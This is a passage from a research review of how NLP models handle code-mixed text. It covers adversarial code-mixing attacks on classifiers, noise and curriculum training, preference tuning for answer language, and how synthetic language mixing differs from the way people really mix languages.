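*Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (Huang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) used noise to help models that had learned a task only in English handle other languages. In a multilingual encoder, the vectors for "cat" and the French *chat* are close but not identical, so the French word can be treated as the English word with a little noise added. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere in a small region around "cat" should also give that answer for *chat*, without any French in the task training.

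They compared three ways of training mBERT to tolerate such noise. The first finds the worst noise within a small region around each vector, as in Mądry and colleagues' objective. The second picks noise at random from such a region. The third randomly replaces English words with English synonyms instead of adding noise to the vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs and all test languages. In PAWS-X, which covers seven languages, a model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

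| Training on English examples | PAWS-X | XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 66.0 |
| With worst-case noise | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| With random noise | 85.5 | 66.0 |
| With random synonyms | 85.4 | 67.6 |

Random changes did at least as well as worst-case noise on both tests. Worst-case training was far better in Jia and colleagues' experiments with English synonyms, but there an attacker was searching for the model's weak points. Huang and colleagues point out that the differences between languages are not designed to fool a classifier, so preparing for the average case makes more sense. The same argument applies to people who mix languages, since they don't choose their words to cause errors either.

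On XNLI, only the synonyms helped, and they helped most in languages that differ greatly from English. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.7% in Hindi but fell from 82.3% to 81.0% in English. Huang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of neighbouring words define a more realistic region than a simple box around each vector.

As with CAT, the gains were larger when the two sentences of a pair were in different languages, but Huang and colleagues used no foreign words in the task training. Synonyms, like translations, can remove exact matches between two sentences, so both methods may work partly by making the model less dependent on shared words.

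### Making the mixing heavier by degrees

Throughout training, CAT replaces about half of the phrases it can match. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that heavy replacement can hurt because it removes the context from which a model could learn what the foreign words mean. In one example, "All the services were great" becomes "todas les services waren great", with Spanish, French and German words. In the lighter version, "All les services were great", only "the" is replaced, so the model can more easily learn that *les* corresponds to "the". It can then use *les* as context for learning *waren*.

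Their method, progressive code-switching, starts with English sentences and raises the share of replaced words each time the model stops improving. It replaces the least relevant words first, treating them as easier, and leaves the important ones for later stages. To score each word's relevance, the program takes a prediction from a model already trained on the task and traces it back through the model's layers. In a positive review, for example, "services" and "great" score highest.

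A model trained this way can forget the earlier stages, so the program keeps returning to them. At stage $k$, it draws examples from stage $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\,i-k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\,j-k}}$$

At the third stage, for instance, about 67% of the examples come from that stage, 24% from the second and 9% from the first.

On the six languages of PAWS-X other than English, mBERT averaged 86.3% with this method and 84.8% with random mixing. When Li and colleagues reversed the stages, so that the heaviest mixing came first, the model still scored 85.7%, so the order of the stages explains less than half of the advantage over random mixing. Heavy replacement can't be harmful in itself, because the full method ends by replacing every word it can. The risk seems to lie in training on heavily mixed sentences too early.

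Huang and colleagues' synonym model averages 84.1% on the same six languages, less than a point below random mixing. The two teams trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on this task much of the benefit of mixing comes from varying the words, and less from using foreign ones. Li and colleagues also tested their method on news classification and on requests to a digital assistant, but always on sentences in a single language.

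Training only on mixed sentences can also make a model worse at unmixed ones. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to judge how harmful a Bangla request is. They made mixed versions by aligning each request with a translation, using the same tool as Bumblebee, and replacing about 40% of its words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the average F1 score over the four harm levels.

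| Training text | Tested on unmixed Bangla | Tested on mixed Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed Bangla | 87.2 | 76.3 |
| Mixed Bangla | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| Both, and Bangla in Latin letters | 87.8 | 88.3 |

Training on mixed text removed most of the loss on mixed requests but lowered the score on ordinary ones by six points. Training on all the versions together avoided this drop, although that model also had three times as many examples. The same program generated the mixed requests for both training and testing, so the score of 88.3 may be too high for requests that people write.

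#### Graded mixing in large language models

*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers of language models, recommends introducing code-mixed data in order of difficulty. For language models, the evidence that order matters is weaker than the evidence that mixed data helps. In *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Qwen 2, an open Chinese model, in three stages of a billion tokens each. The first stage mixed Korean and English words, the second alternated between Korean and English sentences, and the third used unmixed text in both languages.

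On a Korean knowledge test, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 46.5% before this training and 54.1% after it. Training on unmixed Korean and English text alone raised the score only to 49.8%. A smaller version trained on all three kinds of text in random order scored 38.5%, compared with 39.1% in the planned order and 29.0% with unmixed text alone. Nearly all of the gain over unmixed text therefore came from adding the mixed text, not from the order. Order made more difference to English-to-Korean translation, where the score was 61.2 in random order and 63.8 in the planned order.

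Unlike Li and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues also tested a model on mixed input. They gave the smaller version harmful requests, and another language model rated how well it understood them. Compared with training on unmixed text, the three stages raised the rating from 80.3 to 85.4 for requests that mixed Korean and English, from 84.7 to 86.7 for Korean requests, and from 90.1 to 90.4 for English ones. Mixed requests improved the most, as one would hope, although GPT-4o wrote the mixed training text and the ratings also came from a language model.

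### Instruction tuning and preference training

Most language models go through a further stage called instruction tuning, in which they learn from examples of instructions and good responses. Mohamed and colleagues used it to teach Llama 8B to mix languages. They took English sentences of more than 70 words from TED talks, with their translations into Arabic, Chinese, French and German. Each of about 14,600 examples contained an English sentence, one translation, and an instruction to rewrite the English with some of the nouns switched into the other language. None of the examples involved answering questions about mixed text.

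They then tested it on the reading, general-knowledge and inference items from their comprehension experiments. Before tuning, switching nouns had lowered its score from 59% to 48% with Arabic and to 52% with French. Tuning recovered four of the eleven points lost with Arabic and three of the seven lost with French.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the model answers in the training data and the test items, using the same two-step method of marking nouns and filling them in. The tuned model may therefore have learned to handle Claude's way of switching nouns rather than code-mixing in general. Mohamed and colleagues had a second set of test items, with randomly chosen words replaced, that could have helped test this, but they report no results on it for the tuned model. The gain could also come from practice in matching words between English and the other languages. Comparing the tuned model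 with one tuned to translate the same sentences would have helped test that explanation.

They conclude that fine-tuning is more reliable than telling a model in the prompt that the text mixes languages. That is true of Llama 8B, which scored lower with the added prompt, but they didn't fine-tune any other model.

#### Choosing the language of the answer

A chat model can understand a mixed-language question and still answer in the wrong language. Most annotators expected an English answer to questions like "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *OLA* that GPT-5.1 answered only 24% of such questions in English. The models they tested nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it, so the difficulty was inferring which language the user wanted.

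To correct this, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They built 1,079 pairs from mixed Korean–English prompts. In each pair, only the preferred response was in the prompt's matrix language. The table shows the percentage of responses that the model, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1, gave in the expected language.

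| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English with Korean phrases | 57.36 | 66.28 |
| Korean with English phrases | 99.29 | 99.65 |
| English with Chinese phrases | 32.47 | 49.07 |
| Chinese with English phrases | 97.42 | 95.94 |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.84 | 83.96 |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.90 | 43.77 |

Only the first two kinds of prompt resemble the training data. Sheth and colleagues conclude from their survey that fine-tuning on mixed text improves a model on similar text but limits how well it generalises to new language pairs. The large gain on English with Chinese phrases is an exception. One possible reason is that the model's original errors were mostly answers in the other language, so a general shift towards English would raise its score for any pair in which the user expects English. The small drop for Chinese prompts fits this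 explanation, though the score for Korean prompts did not drop.

The model got slightly worse in the last row, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it learned to infer what users want. The expected language in these prompts depends on the task. A summary should be in the language of the instruction, while an edited text should stay in its own language, so the matrix language of a sentence does not show which language to use.

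## Whether the protection extends to other kinds of altered text

Training a model on switched phrases does not guarantee that it will also handle misspellings, unusual wording or Hindi written in Latin letters, because the training objective covers only the sentences in $S(x)$. Two models can do equally well on those sentences and still give different answers to a sentence outside the set.

Robustness can still carry over if one set of changes contains another. Suppose that $T(x)$ includes everything in $S(x)$ and more. Then

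$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in T(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

because a maximum cannot fall when there are more sentences to choose from. A model with a low loss on everything in $T(x)$ must also have a low loss on everything in $S(x)$, but the reverse does not hold. For example, protection against Bumblebee with fourteen languages would include protection against Bumblebee with Hindi alone. This reasoning applies to the worst case. CAT lowers only the average loss on random samples, so even here it makes protection likely rather than certain.

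The protection can also carry over if different changes exploit the same weakness. For example, a French word, a typo and a synonym can all mislead a classifier that relies on shared words, so training it to rely less on exact matches should help with all three. But if the model fails because it doesn't recognise a word, learning that *gens* means "people" won't help it read "poeple".

### Hindi in Latin letters

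Tan and Joty usually kept each embedded language in its own script, because words often have no standard transliteration and they did not want to penalise the models unfairly. But people who mix languages often type the whole sentence in one script, so they also ran Bumblebee with its Hindi phrases converted to Latin letters, using published dictionaries. The table shows XNLI accuracy in per cent, with Hindi as the only embedded language.

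| Model | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 61.35 | 41.97 | 19.38 |
| XLM-R base | 48.62 | 30.01 | 18.61 |
| Unicoder | 49.34 | 30.00 | 19.34 |
| mBERT | 37.70 | 23.41 | 14.29 |

Changing the script lowered XLM-R base's accuracy about as much as using Urdu as a second language in the attack, which brought it down to 29.12%. This happened even though the pretraining data of the XLM-based models included similar text, as Tan and Joty note.

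Some Hindi words look like English words in Latin letters. *Log* means "people" and *the* means "were", so a model that takes the surrounding sentence to be English can easily misread them. Spelling also varies between writers, and a dictionary may supply a form the model has rarely seen. Tan and Joty did not measure accuracy on random mixtures in Latin letters, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary transliterated message would cause an error.

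Tan and Joty did not report testing CAT on transliterated text. None of the eight tests in their comparison of training methods uses it, and CAT's Hindi phrases came from translations in Devanagari. CAT would probably help a little, since it helped with Filipino, which was missing from the task training. But its training sentences give the model no practice in connecting *log* with लोग, the same word in Devanagari. They already had the trained model and the transliterated attack, so the test would have taken little extra work.

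### Respelling and repeated letters

Bumblebee adds other languages to English sentences. *AdvCodeMix* (Das, Basak and colleagues, 2022) instead attacked text in which people had already mixed languages. The researchers trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of Hindi–English and Bengali–English posts in Latin letters, then altered words in the test posts.

The attack first finds the words that most affect the prediction. It replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the probability of the original label falls. If the predicted label changes, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if hiding a word lowers *neutral* from 0.80 to 0.35 and raises *negative* from 0.10 to 0.45, the predicted label changes to *negative* and the word's score is $0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80$.

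The attack starts with the highest-scoring word and first gives it a similar-sounding spelling, such as *valo* for the Bengali *bhalo* ("good"). It then repeats a letter, turning the Hindi *mafi* ("pardon") into *mafii*, and finally translates the word into the other language, so that *bacha* becomes "baby". It stops as soon as the model's answer changes. If no version changes the answer, the attack keeps the most damaging one and goes on to the next word, up to a fixed limit.

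The table gives F1 scores for the two most robust of the five models, mBERT and a small network that processes text one character at a time.

| Model and language pair | Before the attack | Up to 2 words changed | Up to 4 words | Up to 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Hindi–English | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Character network, Hindi–English | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| mBERT, Bengali–English | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
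| Character network, Bengali–English | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

With up to eight changes, the five models lost an average of 53 points in Hindi–English and 51 in Bengali–English. But the posts average only 12 words in Hindi–English and 15 in Bengali–English, so eight changes can alter most of a post. With two words changed, which is closer to what a careless typist might produce, mBERT lost 17 points in Hindi–English and 8 in Bengali–English.

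It is hard to tell which of the three changes caused the damage, because Das and colleagues report how much of the vocabulary each method can alter (80% to 93%) but not how often each one changes a prediction. They also have no baseline with random changes, so the benefit of choosing the most important words is unknown.

Das and colleagues' check on meaning is weak because they did not ask volunteers whether the altered posts kept the same sentiment. Instead, volunteers rated how similar the posts were to the originals, from 0 (most similar) to 4 (least similar). The average for mBERT's Hindi–English posts with up to eight changes was 1.04, which suggests that readers found them fairly similar. One post was rated 0.375 even though *pyar* ("love") had become *paaarr* and *andar* ("inside") had become *insiderr*. The paper acknowledges that people repeat letters for emphasis or humour, which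 can change the sentiment, so a post that was neutral with *pyar* may no longer be neutral with *pyaarr*.

Das and colleagues tested no defence against their attack. CAT's training sentences include language switches, but none of them include respellings or repeated letters.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

A direct test would train a model on switched phrases and attack it with misspellings. The closest controlled experiment comes from machine translation. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) trained models on text with one kind of error and tested them on text with other kinds. The models translated French, German and Czech into English and processed each word as a sequence of characters.

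One program shuffled all the letters of each word, so that "noise" might become "iones". Another replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "noide". For natural errors, Belinkov and Bisk collected mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then substituted them for the correct spellings wherever those words occurred. In French, this changed about 40% of the words.

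The table gives the results for French as BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
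| Scrambled words and typos | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each model did well on the kind of error it was trained on, but training on one kind did not help with the others. Training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 3.11.

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on fully scrambled words also protected against two milder kinds of scrambling that full scrambling includes. One swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, and the other shuffles every letter except the first and last. The model trained on fully scrambled words scored over 39 on both. The model trained only on swapped letters did not have the same protection against broader scrambling, scoring 33.64 when the inner letters were shuffled and 2.72 when the whole word was.

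Belinkov and Bisk examined the models' weights and found that the model trained on scrambled words weighted letters nearly equally regardless of position, so it had largely learned to ignore their order. That makes "iones" as easy to read as "noise", but it doesn't help with "noide", which contains a wrong letter.

They also built a model that represents each word by the average of its letters, so it ignores letter order. Trained without noise, it scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 4.27 with keyboard typos. This is the clearest example of protection that depends on a shared feature, in this case the letter average, which scrambling preserves and typos change.

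#### Combining several kinds of error

The model trained on all three kinds of error handled every kind. It had the highest average score, though it was not the best on any single kind. On clean French, it scored 5.6 points lower than the model trained on clean text. The results were similar in German and Czech, where it scored 3.5 and 4.7 points lower on clean text.

The mixture only works if the model can learn all the patterns. When Belinkov and Bisk trained the letter-averaging model on the same mixture, its French scores fell to about 3 on every kind of noise.

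Training the main model on two kinds of artificial error, scrambled words and typos, barely helped it with natural errors. It scored 18.71 on them, compared with 17.42 after training on clean text. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, roughly a third came from the sound of the word and another third were missing letters, and neither artificial method produces these. Correcting spelling before translation was not enough either. Google's spell-checker raised Google Translate's score on French with natural errors from 16.7 to 21.4, still far below its 43.3 on clean text.

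The scores of 36.00 and 31.77 on natural errors are probably somewhat too high. The program drew the training and test errors from the same list, which has an average of only 2.7 misspellings for each French word, so the models had already seen many of the test misspellings and might do worse on new ones.

These were small translation models trained only on the experiment's data. XLM-R was trained on a large part of the web, including many misspellings, so it probably starts with some protection and may generalise better. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that training on switched phrases will help with respelled words, because these two kinds of change have even less in common than scrambled letters and typos.

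### Natural rewordings

In *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) studied a milder change, in which a sentence is reworded but keeps the same translation. For instance, the multilingual translation model M2M-100 correctly translated a Portuguese request that began with "por favor" ("please"). When the request began with the rarer synonym "por obséquio", the translation began with "For obsession".

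They used data from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of about 300 accepted translations for each English sentence. They trained M2M-100 to translate ten randomly chosen versions of each sentence back into English. As a control, they trained a second model on only the most common version. They trained a third on the most common version and nine copies of it altered by a program. In Hungarian and Portuguese, the program changed characters and capital letters. In Japanese, it imitated natural rewordings by dropping or changing pronouns and adding particles, small words that can add emphasis. The table gives BLEU scores on the full range of natural wordings.

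| Training | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this data | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Most common version | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Most common version and altered copies | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Ten natural versions | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Bremerman and colleagues conclude that artificial changes bring some of the benefit of natural ones, especially in Japanese, but the control suggests that most of this apparent benefit came from practice with Duolingo's short sentences. Adding the altered copies to the most common version brought almost no improvement, and the Japanese score was slightly lower with them.

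Training on natural rewordings did help in languages missing from the training. On Korean, models trained on rewordings in another language scored 64.0, compared with 59.4 for models trained on the most common versions. On Vietnamese, the scores were 68.1 and 64.5.

Training on rewordings helped much less with other kinds of noise. On Japanese internet text with slang and errors, the trained models did worse than the original M2M-100, but the subject matter had also changed, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The same training helped slightly on Duolingo sentences with artificial character errors. It helped more on the Japanese sentences in which a program had imitated natural rewordings, as expected, since these overlapped with the training data.

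In these experiments, robustness transferred more easily to the same kind of change in a new language than to a new kind of change. CAT's gains on Filipino and Indonesian also involve the same kind of change in new languages, so they are little evidence that CAT would help with respelling.

Bremerman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Karpukhin and colleagues whose title states a more favorable result for artificial noise: *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how closely the artificial errors resemble the natural ones.

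### Four ways of mixing languages

Changing the method of mixing also changes the sentences a model has to handle. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, from October 2026, compares four methods on one task. Models had to decide whether a sentence from Romanian news was satire after a program had switched parts of it into English, German, French or Italian.

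Random replacement translates half of the words one at a time. Phrase translation picks out key phrases and translates some of them. The dependency method uses grammatical analysis to find and translate a larger unit, such as a whole clause. In the fourth method, a language model writes the mixed sentence. The table gives F1 scores without fine-tuning.

| Model | Unmixed Romanian | Random replacement | Phrase translation | Dependency method | Language model |
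|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 31.1 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Four of the ten models in the benchmark lost more than ten points on text altered by random replacement, including Gemma 3 27B, which lost 18.8. GPT-5 mini lost 4.4 points and GPT-6 Luna lost 2.7. On text from the other three methods, the newer models lost less than two points.

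Random replacement also changes more of the sentence. Its output scored 36 to 41, depending on the language, on a standard index of how heavily a text mixes languages, compared with 16 to 27 for the other methods. The additional loss may therefore come partly from heavier mixing and partly from damaged sentences. Human reviewers accepted fewer than 20% of the random mixtures they checked, but more than 60% of those from the dependency method and the language model.

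The weaker models mostly failed by labelling odd text as satire. Gemma 3 27B wrongly labelled 76.3% of the ordinary sentences as satire in plain Romanian and 97.9% after random replacement. GPT-5 mini instead missed more satire, with the share it missed rising from 28.0% to 40.3%. Its overall loss was small despite this increase, and its false alarms fell slightly.

GPT-5 mini scored 59.6 on the mixtures that reviewers had accepted, almost ten points lower than on the full test set. The benchmark's explanation is that capable models overreact to some patterns in synthetic text. A simpler explanation is that the reviewers' sample was harder. GPT-5 mini scored only 60.1 on the 50 unmixed sentences from which these mixtures came, so mixing lowered its score by about half a point. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few source sentences.

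Fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 27B's score on Romanian mixed with English from 30.3 to 74.0 for random replacement and from 40.8 to 75.9 for the dependency method, nearly closing the gap between the two. However, the training set contained sentences from all four methods, and the benchmark includes no results for a model trained on one method and tested on another. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn to handle several kinds of mixing together, as Belinkov and Bisk's model did with three kinds of error, but not whether training on translated phrases would help with randomly replaced words. Testing this would require no new data, because the dataset records which method produced each sentence.

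## Whether the protection extends to the way people really mix languages

The mixed sentences in Tan and Joty's tests of CAT all came from programs, as did those in Birshert and Artemova's tests of their defence. People mix languages in ways that these programs can't fully reproduce, so a defence that works on the programs' sentences may do little for bilingual users.

### How natural mixing differs from the attacks

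Most people who mix languages use two, while Bumblebee's main experiments allow fourteen embedded languages. Some communities mix three. One of the real examples that Tan and Joty give, which begins "dus gewoon calat jaiye" ("so just keep on walking"), comes from a speaker in Suriname who mixed Dutch, Sarnami and Sranan. It contains no English, whereas all of their attacks use English as the matrix language.

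People also switch languages in different places than CAT's program does. Zeng's *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* (2024) distinguishes alternation, where a writer moves from one language to the other partway through, from insertion, where words from one language appear in text that is mostly in another. For *Code-Mixed Probes Show How Pre-Trained Models Generalise On Code-Switched Text* (2024), Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee collected a post that alternates: "siempre me dicen que no sea tan inseguro, i'M tRyInG mY bESssT". The Spanish half means "they always tell me not to be so insecure". One of CAT's training sentences instead contains "ever que i've been out de college", in which the program switched only "that" and "of" out of English.

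Bilingual readers notice switches like these. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected up to 1,000 natural mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and paired each sentence with an altered version. The alteration changes the language of one word at the point where the writer switched (*Code-Switching and Syntax*, 2025). Bilinguals consistently preferred the natural sentence in every language pair. Language models also tended to give it a higher probability, and larger models did so more consistently. The difference in probability was greatest when the altered word was a function word, such as an article or preposition.

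A model can assign a low probability to a sentence and still process it correctly. In Winata and colleagues' tests, random and natural-sounding language mixtures lowered scores on factual questions by almost the same amount.

Informal spelling is another difference. Laureano De Leon and colleagues collected posts such as "first u gotta inhalar el aire hacia los pulmones" (the Spanish means "breathe air into the lungs") and "NO HABIA VISTO QUE HE WAS ALMOST SHIRTLESS", which omits the accent in "HABÍA". Hindi speakers often type Hindi in Latin letters. Writers also combine the two grammars within a word. One tweet in Zeng's data contains *textearle* ("to text her"), an English stem with Spanish endings. A program that copies phrases from a Spanish translation would produce this word only if the translator had used it.

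The programs also don't account for why people switch languages. Tan and Joty mention that the prestige of each language is one influence, and that some people with aphasia, a language disorder, mix more often because they have trouble finding words. According to *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024), whether a reader finds a mixed sentence acceptable depends on the reader's exposure to mixing, skill in each language, age and social status. The usual measures of how much a text mixes languages showed no clear relation to acceptability, so a program can match the amount of mixing in real text and still produce sentences that people wouldn't write.

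#### How encoders represent real and synthetic mixtures

Laureano De Leon and colleagues examined whether encoders represent real and synthetic mixed text differently. They translated real Spanish–English posts into both languages, then made synthetic mixtures by replacing random words or noun phrases in the translations. They extracted a tree of grammatical relations for each sentence from mBERT's internal vectors, and counted the changes needed to turn each mixed sentence's tree into those of its English and Spanish translations. The correlation between the English and Spanish counts was 0.83 for real sentences and 0.69 to 0.76 for synthetic ones.

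They suggest that some of the synthetic sentences lack grammatical structure. But the real sample had only 118 short sentences, and two distances can be correlated even if the trees are wrong.

Their test of meaning gave a much larger difference. They trained three encoders to score how similar two sentences are, then compared the scores for pairs of mixed sentences with the scores for their translations. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.87 for real posts and almost zero for all the synthetic ones. The near-zero correlations are hard to believe, because replacing one noun phrase leaves most of a sentence unchanged. If the encoders had lost the meaning, random mixing would also have reduced XNLI accuracy to near chance, but it lowered the large XLM-R's accuracy by about five points. A mistake such as comparing sentences in the wrong order would be a better explanation.

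The real posts were also tidier than what people normally write, because bilinguals had rewritten them as well-formed sentences and corrected the spelling and capital letters. The results suggest that encoders handle clean Spanish–English mixing well, but they don't show how encoders handle the original posts.

### Attack scores as a lower bound

Tan and Joty propose that a model's accuracy under attack could be a lower bound on its accuracy on the kind of text the attack simulates. Birshert and Artemova make the same suggestion about their own attack. The reasoning is that a model that can handle the worst possible mixture of a sentence can also handle the one a person would write.

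This can be made exact. For a test sentence $x$ with the label $y$, let $c(x')$ be 1 if the model gives the altered sentence $x'$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. Let $z$ be a mixed version of $x$ that a bilingual person might write. If $z$ is in $S(x)$, the set of sentences the attack can build, then

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} c(x') \;\le\; c(z)$$

because the minimum over a set cannot be larger than the value for any of its members. Averaged over all the test sentences, the left side is the worst-case accuracy and the right side is the accuracy on natural mixtures. For the measured attack score to be a lower bound, natural sentences must lie inside $S(x)$ and keep their labels, and the search must find the worst case.

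People often mix languages in ways that fall outside the set, and the inequality gives no guarantee about those sentences. Tan and Joty asked bilingual volunteers to mix some XNLI sentences by hand. For "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases", one volunteer wrote "Aise mamlo mein, the lending fund doesn't get all the interest", where the Hindi means "in such cases". Bumblebee replaces phrases in place, so it can't move this one to the front and leave the rest in English. Another volunteer turned "It's the truth, you fool" into 傻瓜,这就是truth, which moves the insult to the front.

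XLM-R base was far less accurate when Bumblebee inserted Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari. So its accuracy with Devanagari is not a lower bound on its accuracy for people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

The search doesn't always find the worst case either, because Bumblebee keeps only one version of the sentence at each step. When it misses a harmful mixture, the measured accuracy is higher than the true worst-case accuracy, and could in principle be higher than the accuracy on natural text.

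Changed labels have the opposite effect, lowering measured accuracy because correct answers are counted as errors. The bound still holds as long as the natural sentence keeps its label, but it is less informative.

The claim therefore isn't guaranteed to hold, mainly because natural sentences lie outside the set. It is probably still true for the attack with fourteen languages, under which the large XLM-R scored 8.18%. The same model did far better on random mixtures, and natural ones are unlikely to be so much harder. But guessing gives about 33% on this task, so a lower bound of 8.18% is almost no help in judging how well the model serves bilingual users.

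Even with a valid lower bound, only a test on natural text can show whether adversarial training helps these users. CAT raised XLM-R base's accuracy from 29.12% to 48.20% under an attack with Hindi and Urdu. If both figures were true lower bounds, the model's accuracy on natural mixtures could still have stayed at 70%, or even fallen from 75% to 70%.

### Adversarial training and natural text

Tan and Joty expected their method to help with real mixing, but they did not test this. They cite an earlier study in which a system that withstood changes to English inflections was also better at predicting the words of dialect text, which is different from classifying the text correctly. Birshert and Artemova write that their pre-training most likely helps with real mixed requests too, but call this "only a hypothesis" because there was no collection of such requests to test it on.

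Tan and Joty could have run an imperfect test with the Hindi–English inference dataset in the collection by Khanuja and colleagues. The dataset has 1,300 pairs based on conversations, 130 of them for testing. A CAT model is already trained for the task and doesn't need the training pairs, so they could have tested it on all 1,300. The standard error would have been about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a gain as large as CAT's against Bumblebee. The dataset has no *neutral* label, but they could have used the model's probabilities for the other two labels to choose an answer.

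The closest thing to positive evidence is Liu and colleagues' competition entry, in which adding noise to the word vectors raised the F1 score on natural Hindi–English tweets by less than two points. But they also trained on natural tweets, and the noise didn't involve switching languages. Belinkov and Bisk's work is a reason for caution, because training on two kinds of artificial spelling error barely helped with natural ones.

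There is more evidence on ordinary augmentation, which adds mixed text to the training data without using an attack. It is relevant to CAT, which also trains on random mixtures, but it can't show what training on worst-case mixtures would do.

### Further training on real and synthetic sentences

Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021), in *BERTologiCoMix*, compared three kinds of mixed text as additional training for mBERT. In lexical mixing, a program replaces words with their aligned counterparts in the other language. Grammatical mixing combines a sentence and its translation in ways that the equivalence constraint allows. The third kind was real text from Twitter and online forums. For each kind, they trained one model to guess hidden words in 100,000 Spanish–English sentences and another to do the same in 100,000 Hindi–English sentences. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on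 11 natural code-mixed datasets from Khanuja and colleagues' collection.

The table gives the average scores over five training runs. They are F1 scores, except for inference, where the score is accuracy in per cent.

| Task and language mixed with English | No extra text | Lexical | Grammatical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Spanish | 67.81 | 68.07 | 68.64 | 68.51 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 58.42 | 58.08 | 57.90 | 58.25 |
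| Finding names, Spanish | 59.50 | 59.39 | 59.88 | 60.46 |
| Finding names, Hindi | 75.55 | 76.53 | 76.86 | 76.86 |
| Parts of speech, Spanish | 93.35 | 93.84 | 93.74 | 93.68 |
| Parts of speech, Hindi (dataset A) | 87.49 | 88.00 | 87.79 | 88.00 |
| Parts of speech, Hindi (dataset B) | 63.40 | 64.09 | 63.79 | 63.38 |
| Language of each word, Spanish | 95.99 | 96.09 | 96.06 | 96.12 |
| Language of each word, Hindi | 95.80 | 95.32 | 95.41 | 94.60 |
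| Question answering, Hindi | 71.95 | 70.53 | 70.11 | 73.54 |
| Inference, Hindi | 63.25 | 62.94 | 55.19 | 60.00 |
| Mean of all eleven | 75.68 | 75.72 | 75.03 | 75.76 |
| Mean without the last two tasks | 77.48 | 77.71 | 77.79 | 77.76 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that real text gives the best improvement and that synthetic text tends to make the model worse than no extra training. Mazumder and Anil repeat the finding about real text in their 2026 survey. The table offers little support for either conclusion. Real text and grammatical mixing each beat no extra text on seven of the eleven datasets, and lexical mixing does so on six. On average, real text is only 0.08 points better than no extra text and 0.05 points better than lexical mixing.

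The low average for grammatical mixing comes from the inference task, where its score of 55.19 has a standard deviation of 6.5 points between training runs and the test has only 130 pairs. Question answering, where real text has its largest advantage, is also unreliable, because the test has 63 questions and the score of 73.54 has a standard deviation of 3.9.

Without these two tasks, all three kinds of mixed text are 0.2 to 0.3 points better than no extra text, and grammatical mixing is slightly better than real text. Many of the remaining differences are also within a standard deviation. One of the clearer differences is that real text lowered the score for identifying the language of Hindi and English words by 1.2 points.

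The real text also had the advantage of coming from social media and forums, like much of the test data, whereas the synthetic Hindi–English sentences came from a general collection of translations. Santy and colleagues suggest that real text may help with finding names in Hindi–English text because it contains more knowledge about the world, which is unrelated to how people mix languages. They did not train a model on unmixed social media posts, which would have separated the effect of these advantages from the effect of real mixing.

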